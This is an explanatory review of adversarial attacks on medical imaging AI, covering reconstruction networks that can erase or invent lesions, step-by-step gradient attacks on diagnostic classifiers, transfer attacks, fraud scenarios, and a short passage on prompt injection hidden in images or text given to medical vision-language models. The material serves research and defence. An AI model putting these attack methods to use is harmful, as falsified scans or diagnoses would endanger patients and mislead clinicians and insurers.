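# Adversarial perturbations in medical imaging: how learned image reconstruction can erase or invent pathology

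## How scanners form images and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, found by optimisation, that makes the output as wrong as possible or wrong in a way the attacker has chosen. Most research on such perturbations in medicine concerns networks that classify finished scans, for example as healthy or diseased. But neural networks are now also used earlier, to form the scan itself. An MRI or CT scanner records raw measurements, and software computes the image from them. When that software is a neural network, a perturbation of the measurements can alter the anatomy in the image, removing a lesion or adding one in a patient who has none. The radiologist usually has only the finished image to work from.

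### What MRI and CT measure

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen nuclei in the body emit a faint radio signal, which receiver coils pick up. Extra magnetic fields that vary across the body shift the signal's phase according to where it comes from. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as a result, the signal received at each moment equals one value of the image's Fourier transform. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns of every spacing and direction, and each measurement gives the strength and phase of one pattern. Radiologists call the full set of these values k-space. Values near its centre describe the broad patterns, which set overall brightness and contrast, while those farther out describe the fine patterns that form edges and small details.

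Filling k-space takes time. According to the same tutorial, a standard brain examination lasts 20 to 30 minutes and a cardiac examination lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and patients have to keep still for much of the scan.

In CT, each detector reading gives the total X-ray attenuation along one straight line through the body. The readings from all angles form a sinogram. Taking fewer readings or using a weaker X-ray beam lowers the patient's radiation dose.

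One equation, the forward model, covers both machines:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the image, written as a list of n pixel values; y is the list of m measurements; A is an m × n matrix that encodes the physics of the scanner; and e is noise. In CT, A is a discrete Radon transform, which sums the image along lines. For MRI with several receiver coils, *SDUM* (2025), a paper on a large reconstruction network, splits A into three steps: multiply the image by each coil's sensitivity map (a coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly), take the Fourier transform, and keep only the frequencies that the scanner sampled. Reconstruction is the problem of getting from y back to x.

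### Why undersampled measurements fit many images

The simplest way to shorten an MRI scan is to skip part of k-space. An acceleration of 4 means the scanner collects a quarter of the full data.

A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 unknowns. With a single coil, the simplest case, full k-space also has 65,536 values, and the Fourier transform is invertible, so complete data determine the image up to noise. At 25% sampling, only 16,384 measurements remain. They are linearly independent, so A has rank 16,384. Its null space, the set of image changes that don't affect the measurements, therefore has dimension 65,536 − 16,384 = 49,152.

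That null space contains every image built only from the skipped wave patterns. If h is such an image, then A(x + h) = Ax + Ah = Ax, so the scanner produces identical data for x and x + h, and no algorithm can tell them apart from y alone. More generally, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) write in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the device did not measure. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale.

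Undersampling usually loses more of a small lesion than of a large, smooth one. A single bright pixel contains all 65,536 wave patterns in equal strength, so at acceleration 4 a quarter of its energy reaches the data and three quarters falls into the null space, whichever frequencies the scanner samples. A large, smooth lesion has most of its energy near the centre of k-space, which scanners usually sample densely.

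Assuming a single coil is an important simplification. A scanner with 16 coils at acceleration 4 collects 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers, more than there are unknowns, so in theory the null space may shrink to nothing. But coil sensitivities vary slowly across the body, so the coils' readings are largely redundant, and many image changes still alter the data by less than the noise. In practice, these behave like changes in the null space. Parallel imaging, the standard clinical technique, exploits the differences between coils. Çukur and colleagues put its usual acceleration at 2 to 4, with noise and residual artefacts growing beyond that.

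### Classical reconstruction

The crudest method puts zeros where the scanner skipped k-space and applies the inverse Fourier transform. The resulting zero-filled image agrees with the measurements and contains nothing from the null space, but it looks poor. Skipping lines at regular intervals folds shifted copies of the anatomy over one another, an artefact called aliasing, while random skipping spreads the same error into a noise-like haze. The basic equivalent in CT is filtered back-projection, which filters each projection and smears it back along the lines it came from. It is fast, but *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI*, a review, notes that it amplifies noise in low-dose scans.

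Better classical methods add an assumption about what images look like. They search for the x that minimises

½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term enforces data consistency, which means that passing the reconstructed image through the forward model should reproduce the measurements to within the noise. The second term, the regulariser, penalises implausible images, and λ sets the balance between the two. In sparse regularisation, R adds up the absolute values of the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of localised blobs and edges at different scales. Anatomy produces a few large coefficients, while the haze from random undersampling produces many small ones, so the penalty mainly suppresses the haze. Total variation instead adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours flat regions with sharp borders.

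A standard solver for the wavelet version alternates between adjusting the image slightly to agree better with y and shrinking every wavelet coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the small ones to zero. Compressed sensing theory guarantees that sparse regularisation is accurate and stable under suitable conditions on A and the image.

Total variation produces a recognisable kind of error. In a comparison on emulated very-low-field scans, *Physics-Informed Deep Unrolled Network for Portable MR Image Reconstruction* (2025) found that it suppressed aliasing but left the images too smooth. Strong settings also produce blocky patches. Granstedt and colleagues consider this predictability a safety feature, because a radiologist who suspects that smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off.

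### Learned reconstruction

Learned methods take their assumptions from earlier scans. Engineers usually train a network by taking fully sampled scans, deleting part of the k-space data, and adjusting the network's weights until its output from the remaining data is close to the full image. Network designs differ mainly in how much of the known physics they keep.

Direct mapping leaves the most for the network to learn. The network takes in y and outputs an image, so it has to learn even the Fourier transform from examples. AUTOMAP, one of the networks that Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) examine in *The troublesome kernel*, works this way. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) report the objection that it is unclear which inverse problem such a network solves.

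A second design computes the zero-filled image first and then uses a network to clean it up. The network is often a U-Net, which shrinks the image through several levels and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The method is fast because it needs only one pass through the network, but the plain version doesn't check the result against the measurements.

Unrolled networks bring that comparison back. They copy the structure of the classical solver and replace the shrinking move with a trained network. Round t of *SDUM*, in slightly condensed notation, reads

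zₜ = xₜ − τₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y)
xₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(zₜ)

The bracket is the difference between the measurements predicted from the current image and the real ones. Aᴴ, the adjoint of A, converts that difference back into an image, and τₜ is a learned step size. The network Dₜ then refines the image. A model runs a fixed number of these rounds, called cascades, and engineers train them all together. VarNet, which appears throughout the robustness literature, is one of these unrolled networks. In the very-low-field comparison, unrolled networks beat a U-Net and a vision transformer that had more trainable parameters, which suggests that building in the physics helps.

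Data consistency can correct only the measured part of the image, however, because the correction Aᴴ(Axₜ − y) is always orthogonal to the null space of A. The unmeasured part comes from the network alone. In this version the network also acts last, so even the measured part of the final image may differ slightly from the data.

Generative methods train a model only on fully sampled images and use the forward model later, to reconstruct a patient's scan. The same model can therefore be used with different sampling patterns without retraining. The most common kinds are now diffusion models and the older adversarial networks. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To reconstruct a scan, it starts from pure noise and alternates denoising steps with corrections towards y. Çukur and colleagues rate its detail as excellent but list hallucinations, plausible-looking errors in the image,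 among its drawbacks. Unrolled networks can produce hallucinations too. In the tutorial's example of a brain slice, the supervised unrolled network removed artefacts most thoroughly but added a few subtle synthetic features.

Hospitals already use several of these designs. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* lists Philips's SmartSpeed AI, Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost and United Imaging's DeepRecon as physics-driven, and GE's AIR Recon DL and Canon's AiCE as post-processing. In CT, GE's TrueFidelity became the first commercial deep-learning reconstruction in 2019, according to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images*. The newest products undersample heavily. In October 2026 GE HealthCare announced FDA clearance of its Sonic DL method for two-dimensional imaging, and it advertises acceleration factors of up to 12 for the heart and three-dimensional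 versions. Generative reconstruction remains mostly in research. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 products and found 21 articles about them, none of which included an analysis of hallucinated detail.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

Write f for a reconstruction method. An attack adds a perturbation δ to the measurements and looks for the δ that

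maximises ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who wants one particular error instead minimises the distance between f(y + δ) and a chosen target image, usually by following the gradient of this objective with respect to the input. The bound ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which norm is used to measure δ.

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries and measures total size. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest magnitude of any entry. A limit on the ℓ2 norm lets an attacker concentrate the whole perturbation on a few measurements. A limit of ε on the maximum norm caps the change to each measurement but allows all of them to change by ε at once. With 16,384 measurements, such a perturbation has an ℓ2 norm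 of √16,384 × ε = 128ε. The limits reported in two papers therefore often can't be compared directly. In MRI, values at the centre of k-space are also orders of magnitude larger than those at the edge, so a uniform ε that is negligible at the centre may be much larger than the true signal further out.

Buğday and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10⁻⁶ in the maximum norm, but whether that is small depends on the units of the raw data. A relative budget, ‖δ‖₂ divided by ‖y‖₂, avoids this problem. To show that their perturbation was small, Buğday and colleagues compared the zero-filled images with and without it and found them nearly identical.

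Some authors perturb the image instead of the measurements. Gottschling and colleagues, for example, replace x with x + r and measure A(x + r). With a single coil and a suitably scaled Fourier transform, the choice matters little because every measurement perturbation δ corresponds to an image change Aᴴδ of the same ℓ2 size.

Amplification is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input that caused it. For single-coil zero-filling, it never exceeds 1. A good reconstruction may need a higher value. The single bright pixel described earlier leaves a quarter of its energy, and so half its ℓ2 size, in the data, and a method that restores it completely must amplify that trace by a factor of 2. Large amplification becomes a problem when a method applies it to changes that carry no information about the patient.

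Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and has to estimate by trial which changes to the input are harmful. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes a perturbation against one method and tries it on another. White-box attacks give the best available estimate of the worst case, although the search may miss the true worst perturbation. Transferred attacks give weaker evidence about the second method, because a method that withstands a perturbation made for another may still fail badly on one made for itself.

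### How a good score can hide a missing lesion

Researchers usually measure the damage by comparing the reconstruction x̂ with a reference image x, which may be the fully sampled scan or the reconstruction before the attack. They commonly use three metrics.

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest pixel value and MSE is the mean of the squared pixel errors. Its unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better.
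- NRMSE, the normalised root-mean-square error, is commonly ‖x̂ − x‖₂/‖x‖₂, though some software divides by the brightness range instead. Lower is better.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both images and computes (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)) at each position, where μ and μ′ are the two local means, σ² and σ′² the local variances, s the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants. It then averages over positions. Identical images score 1.

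All three metrics average over the image. Suppose a 256 × 256 scan with brightness between 0 and 1 contains a lesion of 4 × 4 pixels, 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, and a reconstruction is perfect except that the lesion is missing. The mean squared error is 16 × 0.3²/65,536, or about 0.000022, which gives a PSNR of 46.6 dB. A second reconstruction keeps the lesion but has noise everywhere at 1% of full brightness. Its PSNR is 40 dB, so the image without the lesion gets the better score. If the noisy reconstruction loses the lesion too, its PSNR drops only from 40 to 39.1 dB.

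SSIM does no better in this example. With a window of 7 × 7 pixels, 100 of the 62,500 window positions touch the lesion. Even if all 100 scored zero, the average would fall by just 0.0016.

Image-quality scores can also stay high when a real attack adds a false detail. Buğday and colleagues made networks draw a short white line into scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw knee and brain data, and compared the reconstructions with and without the attack. For VarNet on brain scans, the average PSNR was 41.7 dB and the average SSIM was 0.98. For a U-Net on brain scans, the averages were 26 dB and 0.68, far lower than a short line could explain, so the attack must have disturbed much of the image. PSNR and SSIM are adequate for detecting widespread damage but poor for detecting a single false or missing detail.

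Images that look good can mislead in the same way. Fransen and colleagues describe a test of a commercial product that synthesises one type of spine image from others. Radiologists rated the synthetic images half a point higher on a five-point quality scale, but their agreement on whether disease was present fell by about 3%.

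## Attacks on networks that classify or segment medical images

Most research on attacks in medical imaging concerns classifiers. Buğday and colleagues say this is because success is easier to measure when a network outputs a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. They later adapted the basic optimisation method from that research to reconstruction.

### The iterative gradient attack

A classifier h takes an image x and outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis. Engineers train it with a loss ℓ(h(x), c), usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis c. If that probability is 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it, repeating four steps:

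1. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss for the correct diagnosis.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the image back into the perturbation budget. With a maximum-norm budget ε, this means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.

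In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(xₜ), c)))

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget caps each pixel separately. For a small step, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. That sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If their gradients are all about equally large, a step with the right signs raises the loss about √150,528 ≈ 388 times as much as a typical step of the same size with random signs. This is why a network can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on a much fainter perturbation.

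The named attacks are variations on this method. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps from the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the budget. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10, which could change a pixel by 2ε if the projection did not limit the change to ε. They also used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which replaces the loss with the gap between the network's scores for the correct diagnosis and the highest-scoring wrong one.

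### Eye, chest and skin classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) brought these attacks to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained networks on three tasks in which deep learning had recently matched specialists: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Each network began as a copy of ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

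They ran PGD for 20 steps with a maximum-norm budget of 0.02. That is about 5 of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half as much if they run from −1 to 1. They judged the altered images indistinguishable from the originals by eye. They also tested adversarial patches, which are visible but work on any image, because the optimiser trains one patch across the whole training set at varying positions, sizes and angles. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the network had classified most confidently. Accuracy was as follows:

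| Input | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Random guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker controls every answer. Under the white-box PGD attack, the networks also gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%.

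Finlayson and several co-authors published their warning in *Science* in 2019, and much of it concerns money. The preprint cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and it predicts that insurers will start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before they pay for a procedure. It describes a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a network to confirm each skin cancer, such a doctor could perturb the photographs of borderline cases, where a human reviewer could not easily say the network was wrong. A company could do the same to the scans in a drug trial, and an insurer could perturb eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

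Finlayson and colleagues argue that a dishonest doctor who submitted another patient's image, instead of perturbing the real one, could be caught. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs, they note, are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the image with earlier ones. A perturbed image would still be identifiable as the patient's. Their scenarios were hypothetical and depend on payers relying on a network's output. They are more plausible than a break-in because the attacker already handles the images legitimately, but the doctor would still need a perturbation that works on the insurer's network, which he probably couldn't inspect.

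### Easier to attack, and easier to catch?

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same three kinds of image with much smaller perturbations. At ε = 1/255, a single grey level in an 8-bit image, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on eye and chest images and 0.4% on skin images. On chest X-rays, an ε of just 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6%. They say attacks on everyday photographs typically need an ε above 8/255, and conclude that medical networks are easier to attack.

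They offer two explanations. The first is that medical images have fine biological texture over large areas, so many pixels influence the output. The second, which they consider more important, is that networks designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories are too large for a medical decision between two classes. Such a network can fit the training data with a loss that rises very steeply around each image, so small perturbations have a large effect. Their plots show much steeper loss around the medical images than around the photographs. Training smaller networks on the same images would test the second explanation more directly.

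The comparison with photographs is loose because the 8/255 figure refers to targeted attacks, where the attacker has to reach one chosen category, while Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. The number of categories also mattered in their results. When they went from two chest diagnoses to four, accuracy under FGSM at 0.3/255 fell from 16.3% to 3.0%. Some of the gap between medical images and photographs may therefore come from differences in the tasks.

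Ma and colleagues also found that attacks on medical images were easier to detect than attacks on photographs. They trained simple detectors to separate attacked images from clean ones using the network's internal features, and measured each detector's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more likely to have been attacked than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector, which measures how close an image's features are to those of training images from the same class, scored above 99% against all four attacks on all three datasets. Similar detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on photographs. Detectors trained only on FGSM or PGD images also recognised the other attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that the features of a medical image are simple and concentrated around the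 lesion, so a perturbation that makes the network respond to other regions is easy to detect.

But none of the four attacks was designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the loss and search for an image that defeats both networks. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks confined to diseased regions might be harder to detect. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that almost all proposed countermeasures work only against some attacks, barely work against the tiniest perturbations, or fail easily once the attacker knows about them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a detector that disturbs each image slightly and checks how the prediction changes. It reports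 very high detection rates. The detector's designers also report that they could not craft an attack that adapts to the method, but their failure is weak evidence that nobody else will succeed.

### Attacks on segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. The same gradient attack works here, except that the loss adds up the errors at all the pixels. An attacker can also choose a false outline and perturb the image to lower the loss measured against it, which might shrink or move the tumour in the segmentation.

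*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) attacked a U-Net, the most common segmentation design, on the closely related task of detecting and locating faint objects in CT scans of a phantom (a manufactured test object). Physicists can use the network's performance on this task to choose scanner settings. A white-box optimisation attack succeeded almost half the time, both at changing whether the network detected an object and at changing where it placed the object.

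The researchers then used adversarial training, generating attacks during training and teaching the network to answer correctly despite them. The attacks' success rates fell to 7% for detection and 13% when the training also covered localisation, with no loss of performance on clean scans. This setting favours the defence because a phantom is far simpler than a patient and the physicists know exactly where its objects are.

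### Attacks without the network's weights

White-box attacks require the network's weights, which critics say a hospital or manufacturer would keep secret. Finlayson and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, which do not require the target network's weights. They computed the perturbations on a second network with the same architecture, and the target's accuracy still fell to between 0.01% and 37.9%. However, Bortsova and colleagues point out that studies of this kind had always trained both networks on the same data. An outsider would rarely have such a close copy of the target.

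Bortsova and colleagues measured how well attacks work as the attacker's copy becomes less like the target network. They trained pairs of networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope slides of lymph nodes, then attacked one member of each pair with perturbations computed on the other. The pairs differed in architecture, training data, and whether training started from ImageNet weights or random ones. All attacks used ε = 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 2.5 grey levels, which was the largest perturbation size that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. Here the AUC describes the diagnostic network, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that every diseased image scores below every healthy one.

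| Attacked network and attacker's copy | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Both started from ImageNet:* no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *Both started from random weights:* no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
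| Different architecture, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as many other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of the perturbations, the eye and chest networks performed almost as well as on clean images, and the lymph-node networks performed no worse. The damage therefore came from the perturbations' pattern, not their size.

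The last rows support the critics. An attacker who trains a different architecture on fewer, different patients lowers the eye network's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80. Larger perturbations would help the attacker, but transferred perturbations became visible before they became strong. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical networks may not be very easy to attack from outside, which qualifies the conclusion Ma and colleagues drew from white-box tests.

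When the attacked eye network and the attacker's copy had both started from ImageNet weights, the attack brought the AUC down to 0.24 even when their architectures differed. Bortsova and colleagues also tested the case of a hospital with a small private dataset, training the attacked network on about 3,900 eye images and the attacker's copy on ten times as many from other patients. When both networks had the same architecture and had started from ImageNet weights, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. When both had started from random weights, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, although the network was already poor before the attack. The effect of shared weights was weaker for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph-node networks trained on the larger dataset. It tended to be largest where ImageNet training had improved diagnosis most.

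That correlation means the defence can also make a network less accurate. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems avoid standard components and keep design details private where they can. But for the eye networks, giving up the ImageNet weights would reduce the AUC on unaltered images from 0.94 to 0.86, so developers would have to accept more wrong diagnoses in routine use to protect against an attack that may never happen.

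### Foundation models and vision-language models

The networks in these studies are now old, and many newer systems build on foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Some are vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Several developers publish the weights of their foundation models, so an attacker can often download the same model that a hospital's supplier started from. If the eye results carry over, keeping the supplier's network secret protects it less than if the supplier had trained it from scratch.

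White-box attacks still work on newer models. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) used PGD to attack the images given to vision-language models fine-tuned to answer medical questions. The models did well on clean images, but their overall accuracy fell to about 25–26% under attack. Adversarially trained models stayed highly accurate under the same attack. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were also more accurate under attack than those that answered directly, but less accurate on clean images.

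Other work considers attackers with less access. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) computed a single fixed perturbation for microscope images. It caused misclassifications on images from datasets not used to create it, and it degraded foundation models the attackers could not access. The attacker therefore needs neither the target's weights nor a new computation for each patient. *When Background Matters* (2026) assumes that the attacker can only query the target but can compute perturbations on open-weight models. Its attack alters the background of a scan to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area, and aims to produce a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

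Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used white-box attacks on Google's open medical model MedGemma and transferred attacks on other medical and commercial models. They tested 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six imaging methods. With so few images, one case changes a success rate by almost six percentage points, so the study can show that a weakness exists but can't measure it precisely.

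They also tested prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions for the model in the text or the picture. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, had already examined this attack for cancer images, and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, examined it for surgery. Prompt injection requires neither gradients nor a copy of the model. It exploits the model's ability to follow instructions, so robustness to pixel perturbations is little evidence of robustness to prompt injection.

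The effects of ordinary image faults help put attack results in context. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of degradation, 28 of them specific to medical images, without searching for a worst case. On questions about images, the performance of the medical vision-language models fell by less than 20%, while that of Google's general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash fell by 54%. For two segmentation models, nine of the 15 most damaging degradations were specific to medicine. Adapting a model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights unchanged, led to nearly twice the performance loss of full fine-tuning. Models can therefore fail badly without an attacker, and a model that handles ordinary faults well may still be vulnerable to a deliberate search for a worst case.

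### Pixel control and human review

Transfer results provide much less evidence about the other half of the objection, that a real attacker couldn't set every pixel exactly. Bortsova and colleagues assume that the altered image goes straight into the network, and the PGD experiments of Finlayson and Ma also use digital images. In practice, an image may be resized, compressed or rounded first. If an attacker added the chest X-ray perturbation of 0.3/255 to an ordinary 8-bit image and saved the result in the same format, rounding would remove it completely, because no pixel would have changed by as much as half a grey level. A perturbation of one full grey level would survive rounding, though perhaps not compression. Many medical files also store finer gradations than 8 bits, so they could preserve smaller perturbations.

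An attacker needs less control over the computer system to use a patch. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor sticking one to the camera lens, so that every photograph already contains the attack when it reaches the computer. However, they tested their patches only digitally, and anyone who looked at the photograph would see the patch.

A doctor who looks at the image is also a check on subtler attacks. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used a generative model to alter X-rays in ways that substantially changed classifiers' predictions. None of the defences it tested restored the classifiers to their performance on clean images. Yet clinicians judged that the diagnosis had changed in only 4.1% of cases, so a radiologist who read those X-rays independently would usually have noticed that the classifier was wrong. The check disappears where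 software decides alone, as in the insurance scenarios, and it weakens if radiologists defer to the software.

An attacker can also change the anatomy shown in an image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained generative networks to insert cancer into healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. The changes were not restricted to small pixel differences, so they are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense. Of 363 mammograms that a diagnostic network had classified correctly, the alterations reversed the diagnosis in 251 (69.1%), succeeding in 42 of 44 removals and 209 of 319 insertions. Calling this a failure of the network is slightly unfair, since a network that reports cancer in an image of a convincing tumour has read the image correctly. The danger is that the image no longer matches the patient,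 which can also happen when an attack reaches the reconstruction step.

Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast radiologists to sort 436 mammograms, half of them altered, into real and fake. The radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best of them also recognised 94% of the real images, while the least experienced was right on 53% of all images, close to guessing. Next, the radiologists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images with the differences displayed alongside. On a new set of mammograms, two detected clearly more fakes (up from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%), two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. All five knew they were looking for fakes, unlike a radiologist reading scans on a normal day.

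## How an attack on image reconstruction differs from an attack on a classifier

The gradient search that works against classifiers also works against networks that reconstruct images. But a reconstruction network outputs tens of thousands of pixel values rather than one of a few labels, so it can fail in different ways, and researchers should measure those failures differently.

The purpose usually differs too. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers imagine somebody who wants a false diagnosis. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, note that image reconstruction typically has no such adversary. They study adversarial perturbations to find out how badly a method can perform in the worst case.

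### Decision boundaries and continuity

If you gradually blend a scan that shows a disease into one that doesn't, a yes-or-no classifier has to switch its answer at some point. Two almost identical images on either side of that point get opposite answers, and training can only change where the switch happens.

Image reconstruction doesn't require the output to jump. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) point out that problems such as MRI have accurate methods whose output depends continuously on the measurements. They therefore find it paradoxical that deep learning produces unstable methods for a problem with stable solutions, and they call the instabilities of classifiers and of reconstruction "totally unrelated".

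Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, start from the same contrast but expect networks to do well. A reconstruction network has no decision boundary to cross, and many networks copy the structure of classical algorithms that are known to be robust. The standard they have in mind is a bound from compressed sensing theory:

‖f(y) − x‖₂ ≤ C · η whenever ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

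Here η is the largest noise allowed and C is a small constant. Under suitable conditions on A, total variation satisfies such a bound for images made of flat regions with few edges. No method can satisfy it for every image when the measurements are undersampled.

The continuity argument shows that a stable method exists, but not that training will find it. A network built from standard components is already continuous, but a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep, so stability depends on how steep the network is. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) argues that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high, but it also cites theoretical evidence that deep learning can't stably compute highly accurate solutions, even for linear problems.

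The argument is also incomplete for classifiers. The jump must occur somewhere, but not necessarily close to a typical image. A network could in principle have a boundary far from both an obvious melanoma and an obvious harmless mole. So discontinuity alone doesn't explain why PGD reduced the accuracy of medical classifiers to zero, and calling the two phenomena "totally unrelated" seems too strong. Gottschling and colleagues, a team that includes Antun, describe them as similar in some ways and different in others.

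### What counts as a successful attack

Genzel and colleagues ran an experiment that separates errors in reconstruction from errors in classification. They simulated 300 random measurements of each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, reconstructed the image and passed it to a classifier. Then they searched for perturbations of the measurements that changed the classifier's label. The classifier's accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations and fell to zero for larger ones, but in the example they show, a person can still recognise every reconstruction as a 9. This happened whether they reconstructed the images with a network or with total variation. A hospital that passes its scans to a diagnostic network could therefore get wrong diagnoses from good images, even if its reconstruction method is provably robust.

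For a classifier, researchers can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and record its size as one number per image. To do the same for reconstruction, they would have to choose a threshold d and look for the smallest r with ‖f(A(x + r)) − f(Ax)‖ ≥ d. In their 2019 preprint, Antun and colleagues object that such a perturbation may not exist for some values of d. The choice of d is also arbitrary, since a large change in the background may matter less than a small one in a ligament.

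Antun and colleagues test for three kinds of failure, and a network can pass one test but fail another. A tiny perturbation may cause artefacts, a small but visible structure such as a tumour may disappear, and the image may get worse when the scanner collects more measurements than the network was trained on.

They present the results for tiny perturbations and inserted details mainly as pictures. Genzel and colleagues prefer to plot the relative error, ‖f(y + δ) − x‖₂/‖x‖₂, against the relative size of the perturbation. These curves show how quickly a method deteriorates and make methods easier to compare. But Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that the ℓ2 norm is insensitive to several kinds of visual distortion. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022), Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues therefore also examined attacked knee scans with a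 senior radiologist, who could judge whether the changes might affect a diagnosis.

### Perturbing the image or the measurements

An attack on a classifier changes the finished scan, while an attack on reconstruction can change either the image x, before the simulated scan, or the measurements y. Antun and colleagues suggest that an image perturbation could represent slight patient movement or a small difference in anatomy, and that a measurement perturbation could represent noise or faulty equipment.

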